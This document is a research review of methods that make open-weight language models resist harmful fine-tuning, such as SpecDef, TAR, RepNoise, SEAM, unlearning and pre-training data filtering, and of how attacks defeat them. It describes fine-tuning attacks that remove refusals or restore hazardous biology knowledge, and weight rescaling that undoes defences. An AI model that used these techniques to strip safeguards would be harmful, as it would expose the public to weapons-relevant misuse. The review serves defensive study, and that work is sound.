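Rosati and colleagues conclude that a developer should make the loss surface as sharply curved as possible. Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), does this without using harmful data or simulating an attack.

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others by factors called singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature of the loss. The bound is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix multiplied by other factors, which depend on the neighbouring layers and on how well their main directions line up. As long as none of these other factors is zero, a developer can make the curvature as high as they like by enlarging the chosen matrix's singular values.

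Doing only that would ruin the model, so SpecDef adds a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor, which keeps the outputs unchanged. In the two-weight model, weights of (1, 0.5) give an output of 0.5 and a loss of 0.125, and one step at a learning rate of 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.012. Multiplying the first weight by 100 and dividing the second by 100 leaves the output and the loss unchanged. But it raises the curvature along the second weight to 10,000, so a step at the same learning rate now raises the loss to about 3 million.

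At a learning rate of 0.0001, however, the altered model reaches the right answer in a single step. High curvature does not slow an attacker who can lower the rate enough. Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness in the condition-number argument. SpecDef relies on a practical lower limit on learning rates. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a tiny update may leave a weight unchanged. Rosati and colleagues observe that many language models learn nothing at rates below about one in a million. They choose the multiplier so that every rate above the limit makes training diverge. Smaller multipliers can even speed up training, because the gradients are larger.

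By default, their experiments alter the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, altering ten layers takes under 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on general exams changed by no more than a point.

The main language test used Llama-3.1-8B after an unlearning method had suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology, which left its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions at 20%. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised accuracy above 60% in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged within about 13 steps, and accuracy stayed between 19% and 22%, a little worse than guessing.

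Attacks on refusals were harder to stop. Fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers normally made the model harmful in 40 to 293 steps. At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 10,000 left the average harmfulness score about as high as before, although some runs diverged. With a multiplier of one million, all runs diverged and the scores fell to between 2% and 4%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attack on the unaltered model needed 580 steps at the lowest rate tested. A multiplier of 1,000 shortened the attack to about 16 steps and damaged the model's general language ability in at least one run. A multiplier of 10,000 stopped the attack. Optimisers that account for curvature did not defeat the defence once the multiplier was high enough. The most effective one still reached a score of 62% at a multiplier of 1,000, but diverged in every run at 100,000.

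For images, Rosati and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model from which they had first erased nudity. On a set of 205 prompts, a detector found nudity in 32 of the erased model's images. After an attacker fine-tuned the model, the detector found nudity in about 119 images with no defense, 62 with IMMA, and none with SpecDef. In a second test, the undefended model and the one with IMMA relearned Van Gogh's style within ten passes of fine-tuning, while the model with SpecDef had not relearned it after fifty.

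These scores are so low because fine-tuning destroys the model. Like Henderson and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues count that as success, and SpecDef brings the harmful gap to about zero for the attacks they tried. But SpecDef affects training on harmless data in the same way, closing the gap on desired tasks too, so nobody can fine-tune the released model for anything without first undoing the defence.

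### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues then prove that an attacker who knows how the defence works can undo it without a prohibitive amount of compute. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended network. The attacker can reduce this value to the k-th root of M, without changing what the model does, by training a model about k times as large. If M is a million, a model twice as large reduces it to 1,000 and one three times as large reduces it to 100. The attacker's compute grows in proportion to k, but the developer has to square M to make the attacker double k, and M eventually becomes too large for the hardware to handle.

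They tried this on SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million weights whose refusals ordinary fine-tuning removed within ten steps. After they applied SpecDef to all its layers, the attacker needed a model about four times as large for a multiplier of 100,000, six times for a million and ten times for ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That is no obstacle with a model this small, but a tenfold increase in a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be beyond many attackers. Rosati and colleagues therefore still see some value in the method against people with little money or skill, though they do not expect it to stop a state. They also recommend it against accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's safeguards.

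The theorem about cost covers only methods that slow training by enlarging the singular values of weight matrices. According to a companion theorem, this is the only way to raise the largest curvature without limit while keeping a network's outputs nearly the same. This holds if the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not amplify differences much. Rosati and colleagues extend the results to common architectures under further technical assumptions and conclude that any method designed to maximise the time harmful training takes is open to this attack.

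That conclusion goes beyond what the theorems prove. Condition-number immunization and BECON can also raise κ by lowering the smallest curvature, which the theorem about cost does not address, and BECON depends mostly on small gradients. Rosati and colleagues report that defences which flatten the surface are even easier to defeat, but their evidence comes from experiments with particular methods. The theorems also do not cover defences that remove knowledge. An attacker who restores fast training makes the model learn quickly from the examples it is given. If the model never learned any virology, fifty examples will not contain the rest of the subject, however fast it learns them.

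## How have large language models been trained to resist harmful fine-tuning?

Researchers have trained language models against simulated attacks, removed harmful information from the models' layers, and arranged the weights so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model. In the developers' own tests, these methods greatly weakened many attacks that ran for hundreds of training steps, and in one case for 2,000. Attacks that used unfamiliar data or settings often succeeded.

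A chatbot usually already has the harmful knowledge an attacker wants, as the ten-example attack on gpt-3.5-turbo suggested. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tested whether an attack adds anything new. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless text using a chatbot's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Harmful fine-tuning did not make the classifier more accurate, so they concluded that the attack had only used information the chatbot already had. But the test covers only information about whether a text is harmful, not how to do the harm.

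*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences for language models, including MLAC, by their intended effect on the attacker. Twelve aim to stop the model from becoming harmful, and three aim to make it useless if it does.

### TAR and hazardous knowledge

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is a descendant of MLAC. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues first give the model an ordinary safeguard, which pushes its activations on hazardous text towards fixed random values. They then train it against simulated attacks of 64 steps each, minimising

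λ_TR · E[L_TR(θ′)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

θ′ is the model's weights after a simulated attack, E is the average over attacks, and the two λs set the importance of each term. L_TR measures the harm that remains after the attack. The retain loss, L_retain, protects the model's other abilities. It combines the usual prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's current activations and those it had before this stage.

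Backpropagating through all 64 steps would take too much memory. TAR therefore leaves out the second derivatives, as Finn and colleagues had tried with MAML, and applies the gradient computed at θ′ directly to θ. It also measures L_TR at many points along each simulated attack, so one long attack also serves as several shorter ones.

For hazardous knowledge, L_TR is the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, so minimising L_TR trains the model to do this on hazardous texts, even after an attacker has fine-tuned it on such texts. As training progressed, the simulated attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the attack, unlike with MLAC's reversed loss.

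Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on the same Llama model and hazardous questions as MLAC, using attacks of 500 steps. The table shows accuracy, and guessing would again score 25%.

| Blocked subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | TAR after attack, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% |
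| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% |

The averages are far better than those of the other defences in the study, the best of which let average accuracy in biology return to 61.3%. But an attacker can try many attacks and keep the best result. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, while the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. The best attack regained nearly all of the undefended model's lead over guessing. In the other two subjects, the best attack regained a little over half of that lead. All eight successful attacks on biology used a form of fine-tuning, optimiser, learning rate or schedule that the simulation had left out.

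Adding an attack to the simulation can make the model more resistant to that kind of attack. Attacks that combined a phase of harmless training with a phase of hazardous training brought an early version of the model back to 58.7%. Including a short attack of this kind in the simulation reduced the figure to 29.7%. The model also resisted a 1,000-step attack for longer as the simulations were lengthened from 8 steps to 64.

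Much of the protection comes from the model losing general ability when attacked. Where the hazardous score stayed low after an attack, the general exam score was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this because they consider keeping the model capable the attacker's responsibility, but they warn that ordinary users could cause the same damage if their data accidentally included hazardous text. TAR also lowered the general exam score by an average of 10.6 points before any attack.

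### Why "thousands" of steps became "hundreds"

In the abstract of the August 2024 version, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The tests in that version included attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published at a 2025 conference, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds".

Two mistakes had come to light in between. First, the supposedly harmless text in the retain loss contained a significant amount of hazardous material, which left a weakness that an attacker could exploit through prompts alone. Second, a software library had overridden the researchers' instructions for shuffling the data, so the test attacks processed their examples only in orders that had already occurred in the simulated attacks. Other researchers had found that a different order could change the result of a 1,000-step attack,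 and Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this.

After correcting both mistakes and retraining, they found that the model consistently resisted nearly all their attacks for 500 steps, but its resistance varied after that. The average biology score after attack rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, though the set of attacks had also changed. An attacker can shuffle the data differently with no effort, so a defence that depends on the order is fitted very closely to the attacks used in its training.

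### TAR and refusals

The refusal version of TAR uses a preference loss for L_TR rather than rewarding high entropy, because the model should still write a readable refusal after an attack. This loss is low when the attacked model favours a refusal over a harmful answer more strongly than the original model did.

The test consisted of five fine-tuning attacks, each making ten passes over 541 harmful conversations from a collection that the simulation had not used. After this fine-tuning, prompts designed to get round refusals worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% of the time on ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

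This is a small improvement, and TAR made the model easier to misuse through prompts alone. Before any fine-tuning, the prompts worked on the TAR model 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues did not prioritize this figure and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

### Simulating an attack more cheaply

TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update of the defended model, which makes long simulations expensive. PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), runs one long attack and uses the result many times. It records how far the attack moved the weights,

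δ = θ_attacked − θ

and keeps this displacement fixed while it trains the model to minimise

α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the loss on a set of refusals, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term trains the model to refuse even when the attacker's displacement is added to its weights, and the second keeps it refusing with its weights as released. After 1,000 updates, the program simulates a new attack from the updated weights.

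The method rests on a bound for the error in the training gradient. Let T be the length of the real attack, T_s the length of the simulated one and η the learning rate. For small η, the relative error is at most about

η [ aT + b(T − T_s) ]

where a and b depend on the curvature of the losses and the sizes of their gradients. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, but the first still grows with the length of the real attack. Reusing δ adds only a term in η², so it does little harm for a while. The bound assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation.

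The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The simulated attacks lasted 300 steps and the real ones 2,000, on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. After the real attacks, the model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 56%, 39% and 59% of the questions in three test sets, compared with 18%, 18% and 27% for the model trained with PATCHER. The protection was much weaker when the harmful examples came from an unfamiliar collection. On the first test set, PATCHER then reduced the share of harmful answers only from 76% to 71%.

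In *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025), a second neural network takes the place of the simulated fine-tuning. It reads the defended model's activations on a harmful prompt and generates a small set of changes to the weights, which are meant to make the model comply. The two networks train in turns. If p_s is the probability that the altered model gives to a safe answer and p_h the probability it gives to a harmful one, the defended model minimises

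−log σ(log p_s − log p_h)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The second network tries to make the harmful answer the more probable one. Generating an attack this way is much faster than fine-tuning, but the defence then depends on the generated changes resembling those that real fine-tuning would make.

Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote by fine-tuning ten models, with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, on data that was one-fifth harmful. The main text does not give the number of fine-tuning steps. On average, about 39% of answers were harmful with ordinary safety training and 7% with AntiDote. Their headline figure of 52 attacks includes prompt attacks as well as fine-tuning attacks.

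The fine-tuning test was probably mild. Booster, an earlier method that simulates a single step of harmful training, kept the average to about 10% on the same ten models. In the PATCHER experiment, which also used one-fifth harmful data, Booster did no better than ordinary safety training. The two experiments used different models and scoring, but they also used different attacks, and the PATCHER attack updated every weight for 2,000 steps.

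According to Zloczower and colleagues, LoX finds the main directions in which safety training moved the model's weights and moves them further in those directions. It doesn't require simulated attacks or additional training.

### Representation noising

Rosati and colleagues designed representation noising, or RepNoise, to take away the information that an attacker would put back to use. Its loss has three parts:

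L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

L_harmless is the prediction loss on harmless text, and minimizing it keeps the model useful. Because of the minus sign, training raises the prediction loss on harmful text. L_noise measures how far each layer's activations on harmful text are from random noise. If those activations were pure noise, they would give later layers no information about the text.

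The defence includes the noise term because raising the harmful loss alone can leave most of the network unchanged. When the researchers did only that, the weights changed mainly in the last layers, and the earlier layers could still distinguish harmful text from harmless text. An attacker would then need to repair only the last layers. Adding the noise term spread the changes more evenly across the network. Freezing the last twelve of the 32 layers while applying the defence made little difference, but freezing the first ten removed the protection completely.

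The method was tested on Llama-2-7B-chat. The attacker fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates. A separate classifier scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the table shows the range of scores across the three learning rates.

| Model | Before attack | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
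| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Raising the harmful loss only | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 | 0.70–0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.82–0.86 |

RepNoise also worked when the attacker's examples came from a category of harm, such as crime or violence, that the defence had not been trained on, but those examples came from the same collection as the defence's training data. An attacker could break the defence by using higher learning rates with more data, or by using harmful questions from a different collection. Rosati and colleagues consider the second weakness a serious limit, since a developer is unlikely to have data that closely matches the attacker's. The method also needs a safe and an unsafe answer to each question, which makes the data expensive to collect.

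### What the random model shows

The last row of the table comes from a rare language-model study that includes random weights, and it shows a further problem with that baseline. After 10,000 examples, the random model scored higher than the undefended chatbot. With the best learning rate for each, the 2023 formula gives the chatbot a gap of 0.74 − 0.49 = 0.25 at 1,000 examples and 0.74 − 0.86 = −0.12 at 10,000. A model with no defence would therefore count as fully blocked at 10,000 examples.

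Rosati and colleagues explain that a model with random weights, trained on enough harmful answers, starts to mimic their text. The classifier scores this text as harmful because it recognises violent or criminal language, even if the answers would not help anyone commit a crime. The researchers therefore decided that random weights were not a useful control. A score for correct and usable answers would be close to zero for the random model.

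The other tests in this section compare a defended model with an undefended one after the same attack. The TAR results include a row labeled "Random", but it gives the 25% that guessing would score, not the result of training random weights. Most of the attacks also used far more data than the few-shot setting involves. The standard TAR attack processes 64 passages in each of its 500 steps, or 32,000 passages counting repeats. Good resistance to such an attack is encouraging for the few-shot case, but we can learn little from it about how much of the remaining harm comes from pre-training.

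### Making harmful training destroy the model

TAR models often break down under attack as a side effect. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, makes the breakdown its main purpose. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker's step changes the weights by −η g_a, and for a small step the harmless loss changes by about

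−η g_a · g_b

If the two gradients point in the same direction, this is negative, and the attacker's training improves the model's harmless abilities as well. If they point in opposite directions, it becomes +η‖g_a‖‖g_b‖, so every step towards harm makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore minimises

L = L_ul + α L_up + β cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine is −1 when the gradients g_a and g_b point in exactly opposite directions. Minimizing the unlearning term, L_ul, raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker has to take more training steps, which do more damage to the model. L_up is the loss on refusals to harmful prompts, and without it the released model scored close to chance on general tests. Computing the exact gradient of the cosine would require the Hessian, so the program estimates it by changing the weights slightly and measuring how g_a and g_b change.

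The standard attack in Wang and colleagues' tests used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B when the attacker's examples came from categories of harm absent from SEAM's training data. The attacks differ only in learning rate. "Ability" is the average score on four general tests.

| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
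|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model became harmful and stayed capable, while the SEAM model ended up harmless, useless or both. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if harmfulness rose above 10% while ability stayed above 30%. By that rule the weakest attack in the table barely succeeded, although the model was much less harmful than the undefended one. They found similar behaviour in four other models with 3 to 8 billion weights. When they removed the cosine term, attacks no longer reduced the model's ability, so that term causes the loss of ability.

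SEAM also did well when the attacker mixed harmful examples into harmless data. When one-fifth of the data was harmful, harmfulness reached 76.6% in the undefended model and 9.5% in the SEAM model, whose ability was unchanged. This may be an easy case for SEAM, because if the harmful and harmless gradients are opposed and of similar length, such a mixture moves the weights mostly in the harmless direction, away from harm. Wang and colleagues also report good results against an attacker who adds a term to preserve harmless abilities. They leave open whether an attack designed to defeat SEAM could do better.

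The cosine term sets the directions of the gradients only at the released weights. As the attacker's fine-tuning moves the weights away from that point, the gradients change and may stop opposing each other. Zloczower and colleagues make the same objection to all the defences they sorted, that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are released.

Two other methods, CTRAP and SDD, are meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, on the theory that an attacker who undoes this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

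A different proposal, which Casper and colleagues mention in their review, is to train the model on false information about hazardous procedures. An attacker who removed the model's refusals would then get confident instructions that do not work, unless the fine-tuning data included enough correct instructions to overwrite the false information.

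## Does it help to remove the harmful knowledge, or never to teach it?

Never teaching a model a harmful subject works better than removing the subject afterwards, though tests in 2026 have made the advantage look smaller. A model that has only learned to hide a subject still holds it in its weights, whereas one that never saw it should resemble a random model on that subject and remain just as capable on others. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the main study of this approach, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training, but the evidence supports a weaker claim.

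### Unlearning a subject

Pre-training is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model, an approach called unlearning. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is the most common baseline. It fine-tunes a few layers to move their activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, while a second loss term penalizes changes to their activations on harmless text. The later layers then receive noise whenever the subject comes up. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) instead targets the model's predictions. It prompts the original model to write as an expert on the subject and as a novice, compares the two sets of predictions, and trains the model to shift towards the novice's.

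Both methods bring scores down to about the level of guessing. But a low score may mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it and can't retrieve it. Fine-tuning on hazardous papers doesn't show which is true, because a model that then answers correctly may have learned the answers from the papers.

### Training on some facts brings back others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't help the model guess the year of another, so if it now gets the held-back years right, they must have been in the weights all along. Unlearning had given the model a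 general tendency to withhold such facts, and training on some of them undid that tendency for all.

Their definition of removal is strict. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The fact has gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would have looked no different. Nobody can compute this for a large model, but high accuracy on the held-back questions shows that the value is above zero.

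Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Besides the years, they tested questions from MMLU, a broad exam, and questions about hazardous knowledge, with overlapping questions removed. The attacker trained on 628 questions, and the other 157 were held back for the test. They tried three unlearning methods. One was RMU, another raises the loss on unwanted facts while lowering it on other text, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. For each, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back questions by that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. When unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the ratio was at least 88%.

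This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model that had lost all the knowledge could still get some answers right by guessing. If the original model gets 70% right and guessing gets 25%, a ratio of 88% means that the attacker still regained about 81% of the original model's lead over guessing. Fine-tuning brought back most of the years even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material had fallen to 25%.

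The test depends on the facts being independent, so the researchers also made up a list of random names and birth years. A model that had never seen this list reached at most 31.2% on the held-back birth years after training on the others. The researchers then taught the list to a model by fine-tuning and applied unlearning. Two of the three methods kept the recovery ratio below 35%, roughly what a model without the knowledge would score, but RMU did not. Unlearning may therefore be able to remove facts learned in a short, recent round of fine-tuning, but the harmful knowledge that worries developers usually comes from pre-training.

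A low score in this test would be weaker evidence than a high one, because if a method hid each fact separately, training on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger found no such case among the methods they tried, and representation noising also failed the test, even after a wide search of settings.

Even training on text about other subjects can bring the knowledge back. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained unlearned models on unrelated data and recovered almost all of their earlier performance. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on hazardous biology restored a model's unlearned knowledge of cyberattacks, and vice versa. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the unlearning method RMU lowered the accuracy of the language model Zephyr-7B on questions about cyberattacks from 44.6% to 27.0%. Fine-tuning on harmless data, of the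 kind unlearning is not meant to affect, raised it back to 42.4%.

In that study, however, a method that raises the loss on unwanted text lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score to 24.5%, and the same attack raised it only to 27.5%. The model's general exam score had dropped from 79% to 73%, so it was still usable. But the attack was mild, and a model that withstands it may still contain the knowledge.

Hidden knowledge is very useful to an attacker with few examples, because a few hundred questions can bring back a whole subject, including the parts the attacker has no data on.

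### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, varying only the training data. They wanted to leave out biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more science and more exam-style questions.

Checking more than 400 million documents with a large model would have taken too much computation, so they filtered in two stages. They first had a language model extract 6,178 telltale terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject, then used a simple program to search every document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the others to drop. Even the most thorough version of this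 pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the last. This also removed a lot of harmless text. On one labelled test set, the term list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but over half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A looser version used the classifier in the last stage only, where it removed 5.0%.

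| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. The second test presents the four answers separately, so a model cannot compare them for clues. The filtered models scored close to 25% on that test. Filtering had almost no effect on general ability.

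O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the hazardous subject, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that makes a model's activations on hazardous text point in directions unrelated to the original ones. They also tested a version of circuit breaking that trains the model while its activations are artificially disturbed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models treated with either version of circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

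They concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think collecting the data would be the greater obstacle, since the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. But the experiment used a large collection of papers and did not test how well the attack would work with a small one.

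Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract. However, someone who already has the right paper may not gain much from a model that can use it.

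O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching false information. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts and added the results to the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and in several tests the filtered model's score went up. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

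Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite one test in which it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and another in which it gave no lasting protection for a narrow scientific topic. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

### Later tests of the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues included the strictly filtered model in their SpecDef experiments, which measured how many fine-tuning steps a model took to score above 60% on hazardous-biology questions. At the second-highest learning rate, the filtered model was still at 47.6% after 510 steps, while the models with earlier defences had all passed 60% within about 70. At the highest rate, the filtered model passed 60% after about 126 steps, and the others after 20 to 66.

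This comparison is hard to interpret, because the other defences protected versions of Llama, a stronger model with much more pre-training. Even the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model also scored only 52.8% before any attack, which is below the 60% threshold. The unfiltered model is the better comparison, since it differs from the filtered one only in its data.

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the unfiltered model answered 60.0% of held-back questions correctly and the filtered one 45.3%. The researchers then rescaled some of the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, as SpecDef does, but to speed up training instead of slowing it. This took one pass over those weights and no data. The rescaled filtered model reached 54.0%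 on the held-back questions and matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. When the researchers rescaled the unfiltered model to slow its training, it reached only 42.7% on the held-back questions.

The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights. The results for held-back questions are less clear, because the rescaled model was still six points behind. That difference may be chance, given three runs per model and standard deviations of up to five points. The comparison also rescaled the filtered model in a helpful way but left the unfiltered one as released, whereas under the 2023 formula for the gap, the attacker would use the best recipe for each.

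The share of the gap that filtering closed depends on the baseline. If we use the score from guessing in place of the random model's score, filtering closed 42% of the gap before the rescaling and 17% after it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions, so a model might learn to do this from fine-tuning and score 45.3% without knowing any biology. With a baseline of 46%, filtering closed the whole gap before the rescaling and 43% after it.

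### Filtering words, and suppressing a subject during pre-training

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents will miss short passages on the subject in otherwise harmless text, and models can learn from those passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In the more thorough version of the filter, they replaced every medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

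The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For filtering whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. On two medical exams, the largest token-filtered model scored at about the level of guessing.

These figures describe the model before fine-tuning. In a similar experiment, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how fast such models learn during fine-tuning, by counting the tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

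| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In English, 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel. That was enough to make up for removing a fifth of the training data, and the larger model needed slightly fewer tokens than the smaller one.

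The apparent conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering held up against 300 million tokens, may arise because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi mainly measure the loss on every word of medical articles, which a model can lower a good deal by learning their style and common vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* used exam questions about particular viruses, which require specific facts that probably take far more text to learn.

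Suppression, the method in the last row, follows every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that raises the loss on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. At the larger size, this meant an attacker needed about 20 times as much text. It had little effect on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology. Even so, two million tokens is only 0.01% of the amount used in pre-training, and Glarou and Jaggi state that every model they tested eventually caught up.

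A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows that a model can seem more ignorant at release without being slower to learn. Training programs keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared their averages in a small model, the loss on medical text before fine-tuning rose by 11.0 instead of 0.5. The model looked far more ignorant of medicine, but an attacker needed about the same number of tokens as with separate averages. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

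### Confining a subject to weights the developer can delete

Gradient routing is meant to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of the network. During pre-training, examples of the subject update only a chosen group of weights, and the developer deletes that group before release. The developer could keep the full model or give it to trusted users.

Gradient routing is attractive mainly because it may tolerate labelling mistakes. When a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole network can learn from that document. Rathi and Radford explain that with gradient routing, the model could in principle learn from labelled examples to recognise similar unlabelled text. The weights chosen to hold the harmful knowledge would then take up most of what the network learns from that text too. But the method relies on the model's own internal features to separate the harmful subject from the rest,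 and any knowledge stored outside the chosen weights will remain after those weights are deleted. Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison with a recent version of gradient routing to future work.

### What the model learns from everything else

Suppose that a perfect filter removed every document on the harmful subject. Let U, F and R be the scores of an unfiltered, a filtered and a random model after the same fine-tuning on the same examples. The unfiltered model's gap then has two parts:

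U − R = (U − F) + (F − R)

Filtering can remove the first part of the gap, which comes from training on the subject. It cannot bring the gap to zero, because the second part comes from the rest of pre-training. The filtered model has still learned English and general biology and chemistry. It probably also learns new tasks faster, as pre-trained models in general did in the 2021 study with shuffled labels.

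The result with the abstracts shows that filtered models can still understand a passage about a subject missing from their training data and use it to answer questions, which a randomly initialized model cannot do. The same ability should help a filtered model learn from the papers in an attacker's fine-tuning set.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives the extreme example of setting the last layer's weights to zero in a network with useful features. The network then gives the same output for every input, so its outputs reveal nothing about the harmful task. But the features remain, and in one version of the example the network can learn the task in a single step of gradient descent. Training on harmless data can produce such features, so a model with no knowledge of a subject may still learn it quickly.

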